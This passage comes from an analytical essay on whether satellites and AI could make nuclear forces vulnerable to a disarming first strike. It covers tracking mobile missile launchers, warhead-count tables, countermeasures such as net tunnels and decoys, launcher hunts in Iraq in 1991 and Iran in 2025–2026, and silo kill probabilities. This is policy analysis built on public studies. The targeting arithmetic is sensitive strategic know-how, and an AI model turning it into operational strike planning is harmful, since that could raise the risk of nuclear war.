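China's government tends to publicise its military hardware but conceal how well it works. It displayed large underwater drones at a military parade in September 2025, and the state news agency Xinhua described them as "cutting-edge surprise weapons". Such a display can worry a rival navy, but it doesn't show that the drones can follow a submarine. Studeman, however, warned the commission that China had surprised American intelligence too often by fielding systems sooner than expected, and that anyone predicting the state of undersea warfare even a few years ahead was on "very thin ice".

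Testimony is more credible when it goes against the witness's interest or argument. Phaneuf, who sells underwater drones, told MPs that drones would not make the ocean transparent, although he also wanted more submarines to launch them from. Horowitz did not predict a transparent ocean, though doing so would have strengthened his case that Congress should take China's undersea programmes more seriously. None of the witnesses could discuss in public how often an American or British submarine has recently followed a Russian or Chinese SSBN through an entire patrol.

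## What models say about finding mobile missiles

A mobile launcher is easier to see than a submarine because it is a truck roughly 20 metres long with no seawater to hide it. Satellites can already photograph launchers in the open. Pimpale considers finding them the most achievable of the capabilities needed for the disarming strike he describes. The attacker's main problem is time, because a launcher can move after it is photographed and before a warhead arrives.

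### Out of the garrison

In a crisis, Russian and Chinese crews drive their launchers out of garrisons and move them at intervals between hiding places. Both countries run many patrol routes through mountains, because satellite radar views the ground at an angle and steep slopes hide whatever is behind them. Launchers can also share roads with civilian trucks, which gives the attacker many more vehicles to sort through.

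A mobile launcher is easier to track if the attacker sees it leave its garrison, much as a submarine is when it leaves port, because an analyst watching the gate knows which truck to follow. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that satellites too sparse to track launchers might still reveal preparations to move them. A government that thought war was coming might then be tempted to strike before the launchers left. Pimpale expects a state that came to doubt its submarines to respond by keeping launchers on patrol all the time, which would remove the easiest targets for a surprise attack.

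### How far a launcher can drive

If satellites photograph every road in a region 60 times a day, or once every 24 minutes, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 16 kilometres between images. It may then be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain rule out much of that circle, but the circle keeps growing while analysts study the image and while the attacking missile is in the air, which takes 20 to 40 minutes for an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile.

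How much this matters depends on how close a warhead has to land. The table assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, a reasonable figure for a 100-kiloton airburst against a truck. Each warhead would then cover about 28 square kilometres, or 6 kilometres of straight road. The last two columns show how many warheads the attacker would need to be sure of destroying one launcher, first if it can drive in any direction and then if it has to stay on a single road.

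| What the attacker has | Minutes from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could drive | Area it could be in | Warheads, any direction | Warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tracking, 10-minute flight | 10 | 7 km | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| Constant tracking, 30-minute flight | 30 | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 24-minute gap, instant analysis, 30-minute flight | 54 | 36 km | 4,070 km² | 144 | 12 |
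| 24-minute gap, 5 minutes of analysis, 30-minute flight | 59 | 39 km | 4,860 km² | 172 | 14 |
| 24-minute gap, an hour of analysis, 30-minute flight | 114 | 76 km | 18,100 km² | 642 | 26 |

The second row is consistent with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can use many roads or drive off them.

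These are worst cases for the attacker, because they assume that the launcher set off just after the satellite passed and never stopped. Real crews spend much of their time parked and do not know when a satellite has spotted them. A parked launcher may still be there when the warhead arrives if its crew gets no warning. But an attacker that wanted to be certain could not count on this, and a crew with a working warning network would have perhaps 20 minutes to drive away.

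Pimpale writes that launchers are easy to destroy once the attacker has accurate, up-to-date positions. That is too optimistic for missiles with a 30-minute flight, since even perfect tracking up to launch leaves the attacker with more than 1,200 square kilometres to cover. The claim is closer to true for the weapons he has in mind, submarine missiles on low, flat trajectories that travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Even then, a five-minute delay to pass on the positions and program the missiles would raise the number of warheads needed per launcher from 5 to 12.

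The attacker could also send the missile the launcher's new position during flight. Today's ballistic warheads cannot change course after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. A last update at that point in a 30-minute flight would leave the launcher 20 minutes to drive, and the attacker would need 20 warheads instead of 45. Warheads that manoeuvre as they re-enter the atmosphere could take a correction much later. The United States has so far chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, because an enemy might block the signal or use it to divert the warhead. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker would need either a very large barrage or a new generation of long-range missiles. AI could speed up the design of such missiles, but the attacker would still have to build them in large numbers and trust the radio link.

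### How many satellites it would take

An attacker would need two kinds of radar. SAR, the imaging radar in Pimpale's scheme, works best on stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This is hard from orbit, where a satellite moves hundreds of times faster than a truck, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. When a launcher stops, moving-target radar can no longer detect it, so the attacker has to find it again in a SAR image.

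Optical satellites give sharper images but need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for good weather. But using hourly weather records from 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that four American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at once for only 64 hours in the year. Russia or China might send its launchers to far more places, which would hardly ever all be clear at once.

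Most satellites still leave long gaps between images. According to SatNews (2026), a trade publication, commercial radar constellations can pass over a given point at sea several times a day. Planet, an American company, has 21 optical satellites that image a target about six times a day. A launcher can drive 160 kilometres in the four hours between such images, so it could be anywhere within an area of 80,000 square kilometres. Pimpale gives a much shorter interval of about 30 minutes between passes by SAR satellites over any region. The difference may come from counting every country's satellites instead of one company's, and a satellite does not necessarily image every road on each pass.

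In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which does analysis for the US Congress, studied what a military radar system for tracking launchers would need. Fetter and Sankaran report that its most capable design, a set of 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and a similar amount to run for 20 years. The satellites could have imaged a given area at a resolution of 1 metre only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. A resolution of 0.1 metres would make it easier to tell one long truck from another, but would have taken 300 satellites for the same coverage. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion, which was prohibitively expensive, and Congress had already cancelled an earlier radar programme because of its cost.

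In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald modelled the whole sequence from detection to attack. He designed several satellite constellations and simulated how often each would detect launchers. He then calculated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow, and covered the resulting areas with warheads. He did this for two adversaries, one as strong as the attacker and one weaker. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and a few hundred billion dollars. That cost is in line with the 2007 estimate, which implies roughly $160–225 billion for 50 satellites if cost rises in proportion to their number.

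Small satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, with a resolution of up to 0.25 metres. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite surveys ground about 100 times more slowly than the large radars in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of the large satellites would take around 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44–88 billion, compared with $88 billion for the originals. On this crude comparison, the price of covering a country has fallen by half at most, though the small satellites would pass overhead far more often.

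Pimpale's tenfold saving from AI would cut the $44–88 billion cost to $4–9 billion, which a great power could easily afford. But companies already build these satellites in series, so there is probably less design cost left to save.

### What AI speeds up

AI helps most by speeding up the analysis. In the table, cutting the analysis from an hour to five minutes reduces the number of warheads needed against a launcher that can drive in any direction from 642 to 172. Eliminating the last five minutes saves only 28 more warheads. The remaining delay comes from the satellites' orbits and the missile's flight, which software cannot shorten.

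Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in East Asian missiles, questioned in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much satellite data reliably and get the result to commanders in time. AI is a fairly direct answer to his doubt about speed. Software on board a satellite could search each image as it is taken and send down only the suspicious parts, which would also ease the shortage of bandwidth. His doubt about reliability is harder to answer.

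Fetter and Sankaran mention that Soviet highways carried hundreds of thousands of heavy trucks. If software inspected 300,000 trucks and mistook one in a thousand for a launcher, it would report 300 false launchers, more than the 198 real ones Russia has. Pimpale is confident that satellites can tell launchers from other trucks, because the E-8 JSTARS, an American radar aircraft, could distinguish tanks from trucks. But a launcher is a truck, without the tracks and turret that distinguish a tank.

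*The Future of Intelligence*, an article in The Cipher Brief, describes using radar to find a suspicious object and then an optical satellite to show whether it is a launcher, a supply vehicle or a decoy. AI could direct the optical satellite to the object within seconds of the radar detection. However, the optical satellite can identify the object only in the 30 per cent of hours when there is enough light and little cloud.

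An attacker that follows each launcher from its garrison has less need to recognise it from scratch, but must link every sighting to the one before. Suppose software does this correctly 99 per cent of the time. Over a day of images taken every 24 minutes, it would have a 55 per cent chance of never losing a given launcher. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 94 per cent, but the attacker would still lose about eight of China's 132 launchers every day and have to find them again. Taking images more often makes each link easier, because the launcher passes fewer other trucks between images.

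Software could also predict where a lost launcher is likely to be. Heavy vehicles need strong bridges, gentle slopes and room to turn round, so a program with data on every road might rule out nine-tenths of the area. That would cut the 172 warheads in the table to about 17. Crews can defeat predictions based on their habits by choosing routes at random, but they cannot easily change the bridges or the terrain. This is probably the least explored way AI might help an attacker, and its value would vary greatly with the landscape.

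*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that machine learning would have to find and track launchers in real time to support a disarming strike. It also describes ways to make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, for which the authors knew of no complete remedy. A state planning a strike can practise against such tricks only if it has seen them. Fetter and Sankaran note that the defender may never use all its countermeasures in a peacetime exercise, and that the days before a nuclear war would leave no time to learn.

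### The American and Chinese constellations

The United States plans to replace the E-8 with satellites that detect moving targets, and Pimpale expects the first launches in 2028. The aim is persistent coverage, but the number of satellites and their resolution are secret. China has said less in public. Pimpale expects it to have a similar constellation at about the same time, and Fetter and Sankaran report that by 2024 it had launched more than 400 satellites in two years while expanding its use of satellites for military surveillance and targeting.

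Neither programme depends on AI. Pimpale thinks that a satellite constellation able to follow trucks continuously across a whole country could be built today, and that AI would mainly help to combine images, speed up production somewhat and make more exotic sensors possible. If mobile launchers became vulnerable in the 2030s, cheap satellites would probably be a bigger cause than AI.

Both constellations would have ordinary military uses, such as following tanks and ships. A Chinese constellation would not help disarm the United States, which has no mobile launchers, but it could watch Russian ones.

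### How a threatened state can reply

The time between satellite passes also determines how far apart a launcher's shelters can be. If satellites pass every 24 minutes, a launcher can drive up to 16 kilometres and reach a shelter before the next pass, so a 500-kilometre route needs about 31 shelters. If they pass every five minutes, the shelters must be about 3 kilometres apart, and the route needs 150. If there is no gap between passes, the whole route needs a roof. An attacker can cheaply shorten the apparent gap by launching dummy radar satellites, because crews would have to hide from those too.

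Covering a road may not be difficult. Metal netting with a fine enough mesh blocks radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps the microwaves in. Ukraine has already built net tunnels over roads to stop drones. Netting also blocks mobile-phone and satellite-navigation signals, so Pimpale expects governments to cover a few hundred miles of remote roads on state land rather than public highways. Optical satellites can see through the mesh, so the defender would add opaque cloth. He thinks this would all take weeks or months.

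The attacker might then look for exhaust. A satellite can fire laser pulses at two nearby frequencies, only one of which a particular gas absorbs, and measure the difference in the returning light. Detecting a single truck's fumes from orbit would need new, more powerful lasers and more sensitive instruments, and Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research would be well suited to developing them. The defender could switch off engines when a satellite passed, run other trucks through the tunnels, seal and ventilate the tunnels, or supply electricity along the road. By then the launchers would be confined to an expensive fixed network, much like the schemes the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned.

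An attacker could also easily destroy a short network without finding the launchers in it. If each warhead kills launchers along 6 kilometres of road, 80 warheads could clear 480 kilometres, or about 300 miles. That is less than one warhead for each of China's 132 launchers. To force the attacker to use seven warheads per launcher, China would need about 5,500 kilometres of covered road, with the routes far enough apart that one warhead could not hit two. Tunnels through rock avoid this problem because they protect launchers from blast as well as hiding them, but they take much longer to dig.

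Disguise may be cheaper than concealment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose carrier looked like an ordinary articulated truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that analysts could not have picked it out on the highways even with the sharpest satellite images. Decoy launchers instead give the attacker more targets that look real. They need their own crews and fuel, so a defender cannot build them without limit, but four decoys for each launcher would multiply the number of warheads the attacker needs by five.

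Crews also have to hide their radio signals, because satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing when and where they receive its signal. Crews can communicate by telephone line, laser or very short transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran think that a state could afford hundreds of false transmitters for each real one and use AI to generate messages that are hard to tell from real ones.

The defender could also jam or deceive the radar, much as a navy could. Drowning the signal in noise is simple but reveals where the jammer is, so the defender would have to put jammers where there are no launchers too. Creating false echoes requires detailed knowledge of the satellite's receiver.

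Attacking the satellites would have a similar effect. Large constellations make this harder, because a state can lose many small satellites and launch more. They weaken the conventional view that the attacker has overwhelming advantages, which Burdette (2025) describes in a study of how well American satellites could withstand Chinese attacks in a war over Taiwan. SpaceX launches 60 of its Starlink communications satellites on one rocket, but a small radar satellite costs 20 to 40 times as much as a Starlink satellite.

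A defender needs to interrupt satellite surveillance only briefly, because within an hour a launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. But a state under surprise attack would not know to do this, so jamming and attacking satellites help mainly in a crisis, when the launchers have already left their garrisons.

The two most detailed assessments reach different conclusions but agree that cheap countermeasures exist. MacDonald found that radar satellites could track launchers but were unlikely to undermine their survivability, because low-cost countermeasures, some already available, could be used against them. Pimpale accepts that most countermeasures are cheap and quick, and draws on a later paper by MacDonald to list them, but he expects the danger to come before the defender has put them in place. He therefore favours developing the sensors in secret. He also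 estimates, without offering a calculation, that image analysis could find nearly all the launchers of an alerted state that had not finished hiding them.

His argument depends on the defender being caught unprepared, and the American programme makes that less likely. China has known about it for years before the first launch, and net tunnels take only months to build. Pimpale suggests that Starlink satellites might secretly serve as radar receivers, with some other source sending the pulses. Radio receivers on the ground could still pick up those pulses.

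*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, treats mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. On that view, a sensor's performance against today's launchers is a poor guide to its performance five years later. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press conclude from the same competition that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons. Neither work establishes how long launchers might be exposed before the defender adapts to a new sensor, which an attacker would have to know.

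### North Korea, China and Russia

North Korea is by far the easiest of the three to watch. After 24 minutes, a launcher might be anywhere within 800 square kilometres, which is about 1/150 of North Korea's territory, 1/12,000 of China's and 1/21,000 of Russia's. Aircraft can observe North Korea from international airspace on two sides, and weapons based in South Korea can arrive within minutes, so the first row of the table is a better guide than the others. But North Korea's launchers are becoming harder to catch. According to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*, the country tested the Hwasong-18, a long-range solid-fuel missile, in April 2023. Solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling before launch, so their launchers spend less time in the open. Mountains and tunnels also make launchers harder to find than the country's size suggests.

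Attacking China's dispersed launchers would take about 920 warheads, or seven per launcher, if each launcher stayed on one road. The United States has about 1,370 warheads deployed on missiles, so it could attempt this and have about 450 left for silos and all other targets. If the launchers could move in any direction, the attack would take almost 6,000 warheads, more than three times the total the United States has deployed. China also has the industry to build tunnels and decoys quickly, and its AI is good enough to help test them.

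Russia has 198 mobile launchers, more than China. Attacking each with seven warheads would take slightly more missile warheads than the United States has deployed. Russia also has far more land than China, much of it forest. But it depends on mobile launchers for close to a third of its deployed strategic warheads, and it has little AI industry to help it judge whether its decoys would fool an American detector. If American weapons arrived in ten minutes instead of thirty, three warheads per launcher, or about 600 in total, would be enough for launchers confined to one road, provided that satellites never lost sight of them and American submarines could fire from within 2,000 kilometres.

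## What wars have shown about hunting missile launchers

Wars come closest to testing these models in practice, because the crews being hunted do everything they can to survive. The largest hunts for mobile launchers were in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2025 and 2026. In each, the launchers carried conventional missiles, and the attacker controlled the sky and could return the next day for any it had missed.

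### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the most detailed official account of the effort to stop them, counted about 1,460 air strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where launchers might hide, such as culverts and highway overpasses, and about 30 per cent hit factories and other infrastructure. Pilots reported attacking mobile launchers in only about 215 strikes, or 15 per cent. On roughly 1,000 further sorties, crews searched for launchers but bombed something else. Counts that include such patrols are higher, such as the 2,493 sorties in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

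Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. The survey could not confirm a single kill from the air. Iraq probably began the war with around 30 launchers, and 19 survived. Most of the objects the aircrews hit were decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked like launchers on radar and infrared sensors. UN inspectors later found that even on the ground, nobody could tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

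Of Iraq's roughly 30 launchers, 19 survived, so the coalition may have destroyed a few. But Iraq maintained that the coalition never hit any. It said it had scrapped the launchers that the UN did not destroy, and Time reported that there was no evidence to disprove this.

Most of Iraq's mobile launchers had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. American analysts saw vehicles disappear from the bases a few at a time but could not find out where they had gone, and the air planners did not realise that the force was dispersing. On the first night of the war, coalition aircraft struck the fixed launchers in western Iraq, which Iraq had decided not to use. The first Scuds landed in Israel the following night.

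The crews also cut their setup time, avoided radio and radar signals that might give them away, and took their orders by landline or courier. They fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night and could leave the launch site within minutes.

Aircrews usually could not see a launcher even when they knew where to look. In night trials shortly before the war, a real Scud launcher proved "virtually impossible to find" even though the American crews had its exact coordinates. During the war, patrolling aircraft saw 42 launches, but their crews could pick out the launcher well enough to attack it in only a few cases. Even the crew of an F-15E, the most capable aircraft in the hunt, generally could not find a launcher when told that a Scud had just been fired from a particular square mile. The crews also flew above 15,000 feet and stayed near the launch areas rather than over them, which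 Israeli officers thought too cautious.

Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first seven days, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits the hunt with a similar fall. The survey's analysts called that explanation plausible but noted that the rate recovered towards the end, when Iraq fired about as many missiles in eight days as it had in the second week. The hunt may have destroyed no launchers, yet it could still have cut Iraq's rate of fire by two-thirds by making crews stay hidden, so a falling rate of fire is poor evidence that launchers have been destroyed.

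### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and hunted its missile launchers until a ceasefire on June 24. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) estimated that Iran had 350 launchers before the war. It claimed 120 kills by June 16 and about 250 by the ceasefire, which would leave roughly 100. These figures come from *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (Cicurel, 2025), a report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel.

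Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on the first night, 75 on the second, between 26 and 68 a day until June 20, and between 5 and 27 a day after that. Cicurel counts 574 missiles in total, of which 57 hit populated areas. On the last day, Iran fired 16 missiles, 92 per cent fewer than on the first night, while by the IDF's count it had lost 71 per cent of its launchers. At most 16 of the roughly 100 remaining launchers can have fired that day, so the others were broken, cut off from orders, short of missiles or deliberately held back.

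Cicurel attributes the decline mainly to lost launchers. Each launch revealed the launcher's position, and Israeli aircraft that stayed overhead could then follow and destroy it. Iran responded by firing smaller salvos, spreading them through the day and moving its launches further east. It also seems to have used more advanced missiles. Israel's interception rate against missiles heading for populated areas fell from at least 90 per cent to 83 per cent after June 18.

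But *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, concludes based on IDF videos that most of the destroyed launchers still had unfired missiles on board. If so, Israel often found launchers before a launch revealed them, which the coalition almost never did in 1991. This is probably the strongest wartime evidence that sensors have improved, but it comes from videos that the IDF chose to release.

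Estimates of how many Iranian launchers Israel destroyed vary widely. Israeli media reports put the total at 150 to 200, according to the BESA Center. *Israel Destroys at Least 44 Iranian Ballistic Missile Launchers*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, gave a much lower minimum. Some senior IDF sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had destroyed two-thirds of the launchers, and others said about half. L'Orient Today's *Israeli army releases assessment of its 'achievements' in war with Iran* reported that the army's postwar assessment was nearly half. If Iran had 350 launchers, that is about 170, or 80 fewer than the figure Cicurel used.

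Even the highest Israeli figure implies a slow hunt by nuclear standards. Going from 350 launchers to 100 in twelve days means destroying about 10 per cent of the remaining force each day. At that rate, Israel would have needed another six weeks to get down to a single launcher, assuming the last ones were no harder to find than the first.

### The campaign that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on February 28, 2026. American forces under US Central Command (CENTCOM) struck about 6,000 targets of all kinds in the first 13 days, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Israel soon claimed heavy losses among Iran's missile launchers, according to Shoval's *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (2026) and Vilches Arguello's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026).

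American intelligence was more cautious. After almost a month, the United States could be certain of having destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles, according to *US Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. Strikes had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. In April, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, CNN) reported that about half of the launchers were intact. A month later, *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, put the share still in service at about 70 per cent.

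| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | State of Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Israel | Over 60% out of action; 100–200 working | Shoval |
| March 11 | Israel | About two-thirds destroyed | Vilches Arguello |
| March 27 | Israel | Over 335 "neutralized", or 70% of launch capacity | Newsmax |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% working, not counting those trapped underground | Britzky and colleagues |
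| Early April | United States | About half intact, possibly including those trapped underground | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May | United States | About 70% still in service | Oman Observer |

Much of the disagreement is about launchers trapped in tunnels. Iran had spent decades digging underground bases for its launchers, and the United States had few bombs that could reach them. American commanders wanted to save some of those bombs for a possible war with China or North Korea, so in many places they collapsed the entrances and left the missiles inside. Israel stopped counting trapped launchers, while the American estimate may have still included them. American and Israeli aircraft also bombed bulldozers to stop Iran from clearing the entrances. By early May, about a month into a ceasefire, American intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground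 missile sites and that these were partly or fully working again.

Sources told Britzky and colleagues that launchers outside the tunnels were also difficult to track, much as the Houthis in Yemen had been, because crews had succeeded in firing and then moving. Israeli officials privately acknowledged that the last 30 per cent of Iran's capacity would be harder to destroy than the rest.

Iran's rate of fire nevertheless fell sharply. The Jerusalem Post reported that missile fire on Israel dropped from around 100 a day to around 20, and then to four or five on some days. American officials often cited a 90 per cent fall in attacks as proof of success. As in 1991, the rate of fire fell much further than the number of launchers, at least by the American estimates.

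The figures for 2025 and 2026 are also hard to reconcile. If 335 launchers were 70 per cent of the force, Iran had about 480 when the second war began. Eight months earlier, the IDF had thought only about 100 were left. Either Iran had added some 380 launchers in that time, by building new ones, repairing damaged ones or digging out buried ones, or the IDF had overestimated the damage in June 2025.

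The missile counts are also hard to reconcile. Israeli officials said that Iran had 2,500 ballistic missiles able to reach Israel before the 2026 war. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) cites a November report by Bloomberg that Iran had since fired more than 2,200, was making about 50 a month and still had at least 1,700. If Iran had started with 2,500, it could have had only about 700 left, even counting new production and assuming that bombing destroyed none. Some of the difference must come from shorter-range missiles that the Israeli count left out, but Iran probably also began with more missiles than Israel thought. In November, American intelligence put the remaining stock at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence.

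Political leaders had reasons to prefer the larger claims of damage. In June, Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026) reported President Trump's claim that Iran had 22 per cent of its missile arsenal left. A month earlier, US intelligence agencies had estimated that about 70 per cent of the stockpile remained. A Pentagon spokesman had called the CNN report on the launchers "completely wrong". The intelligence estimates are more believable because they contradicted the government that commissioned them, although they reached the public through anonymous officials who may have had their own reasons for speaking.

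### How much AI contributed

AI may be one reason Israel did so much better against launchers than the coalition did in 1991. Israel and the United States both use it to help choose targets. The American military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests what to strike, and Israel has used a program called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza. Such software is best suited to compiling long lists of fixed targets, though it could also direct a drone towards a suspicious vehicle. But the damage counts do not separate launchers found by software from those found by a pilot, a spy or a radar, so they do not measure how much AI helped.

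Several other advantages would have helped even without AI. Israel had started to wear down Iran's best air defences in 2024, more than a year before the June 2025 war (FPRI, 2025). According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), the Israeli air force claimed full control of the air within a few days of the first attack. Slow armed drones could then circle over launch areas for hours, and BESA Center analysts noticed that the IDF videos of launchers being hit came from such drones, not from combat aircraft. The coalition also controlled the air in 1991, but its crews searched for launchers from fast jets at a distance and had to identify each one through a poor infrared picture.

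Israel also had good intelligence before the war, including the locations of many missile bases. It said its agents had used drones from inside Iran against launchers near Tehran. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know how long each attack took from first sighting to strike, and how many real launchers the software found that human analysts had missed.

The outcome does set an upper limit on what AI achieved in 2026. Whatever software the region's two most advanced air forces were using, Iran still had between a fifth and a half of its launchers after five weeks of bombing. Some launchers survived because the air forces lacked suitable bombs, a problem better software would not have solved.

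### From conventional hunts to a nuclear strike

Nuclear weapons would remove the problem that defeated the F-15E crews, who often knew roughly where a launcher was but could not pick it out. A conventional bomb has to land close to a truck to destroy it. If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, as the models in the previous section assume, it covers about 11 square miles, so knowing which square mile the launcher was in would be more than enough. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites the Pentagon's figure that a Scud launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, which means searching 78 square miles. Seven or eight warheads could cover that area.

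In 1991 launchers gave away their positions by firing, and Cicurel describes the same thing in 2025. A government trying to disarm a nuclear rival has to find the launchers before they fire, because by then the missile is already on its way to a city. Only launchers found while still loaded count towards a disarming strike, so the BESA Center's reading of the videos matters more than the total number of launchers destroyed.

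The first day of Israel's June 2025 campaign is a better comparison than the twelve-day total for the peacetime attack that Pimpale proposes, because Israel had surprise, a year of preparation and knowledge of where many of the bases were. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) found that Iran's first reply was much smaller than planned because Israel had hit launchers and silos that Iran meant to use. Militarnyi cites the same institute as saying that Iran had planned to fire more than 1,000 missiles. Iran still fired about 200 that night. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads and one in ten had reached a city, as over the war as a whole, about 20 warheads would have landed.

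An attacker more focused on destroying missiles might have done better. Binnie (2025) points out in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel did not strike all the known missile bases within range of its territory at the start and spent effort on targets that posed no immediate threat. Israel also used only conventional weapons, and Iran had most of a day to organise its reply. A nuclear attacker could hit every known garrison in the first half hour.

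An attacker would face intact air defences in Russia or China, so its armed drones could not circle over a Siberian forest for days beforehand. Trying to destroy the air defences first would give the launchers time to leave. The attacker would have to rely on satellites, and on the models' estimates of how many warheads would be needed to destroy each launcher.

The attackers in these conventional hunts could also survive failure. Israel lost homes and lives to the missiles it missed, but it could carry on with the war. Trump said of ships in the Strait of Hormuz that even if American forces destroyed 99 per cent of Iran's missiles, "1% is unacceptable", because a single missile could hit a billion-dollar ship. If an attacker matched the highest Israeli figure for 2025, 71 per cent, about 38 of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers or 57 of Russia's 198 would survive.

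For the same reason, the American way of counting trapped launchers is the better guide to a nuclear war. Israel could sensibly ignore a launcher behind a collapsed entrance when estimating how many missiles to expect that night, because the launcher could not fire in time. But a government that had lost its cities might wait a week for its crews to dig out a launcher before retaliating. The attacker would have to keep every entrance shut until the war ended, and Iran reopened most of its sites within weeks of the end of the bombing.

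The attacker also has to know what it has destroyed. In 1991, pilots claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers, but nobody could confirm any of them. In 2026, two allies bombing the same country had weeks to study the results, yet their estimates of how many launchers survived differed by a factor of two. AI might speed up damage assessment by comparing images from before and after each strike, but it would face the same decoys and be no better at seeing inside collapsed tunnels. After a nuclear first strike, the attacker would have only minutes to work out which launchers were left and strike again before they fired.

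## Silos, command systems and missile defence

An attacker that could find every submarine and mobile launcher would still have to destroy the silos. It would also have to stop the victim's leaders from launching before the silos were hit, and shoot down any missiles that were launched.

### What it takes to destroy a silo

Silos don't move, so destroying one depends on how much blast it can withstand, how powerful the explosion is and how close it happens. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half the warheads land. Hardness and yield together set the lethal radius, *R*, within which an explosion destroys the silo. The chance that one warhead succeeds is then roughly:

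*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

If *R* and the CEP are both 100 metres, *P* is 50 per cent. Halving the CEP raises it to 94 per cent. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so achieving the same gain without better accuracy would take a warhead eight times as powerful. A warhead with half the CEP also needs only an eighth of the yield to keep *P* at 50 per cent, and Pimpale's plan to destroy silos with little fallout is based on this.

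In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief on their 2017 article, Lieber and Press estimate that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. By the formula, this increase requires a fivefold rise in the ratio of *R* to CEP. Without better accuracy, yield would have had to rise about 120-fold. Lieber and Press attribute the improvement to better missile guidance and better ways for a submarine to determine its own position.

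*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) reaches a similar figure but attributes it to a new fuze, which the US Navy began receiving in 2009. The older fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly long passed over the silo and exploded too far beyond it to destroy it. The newer fuze measures the warhead's altitude on the way down, estimates how far off course it is, and detonates it at a height from which the blast will still destroy the silo.

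The table applies their figures for a 100-kiloton warhead to the 136 silos Russia had in 2017, with two warheads aimed at each. It assumes that every warhead arrives and that each succeeds or fails independently. Hardness is in pounds per square inch (psi), and 10,000 psi is nearly 700 times normal air pressure.

| Silo hardness | Fuze | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving two warheads each, on average |
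|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 psi | Older | About 50% | 34 |
| 10,000 psi | Newer | 86% | 3 |
| 2,000 psi | Older | 83% | 4 |
| 2,000 psi | Newer | 99% | Almost none |

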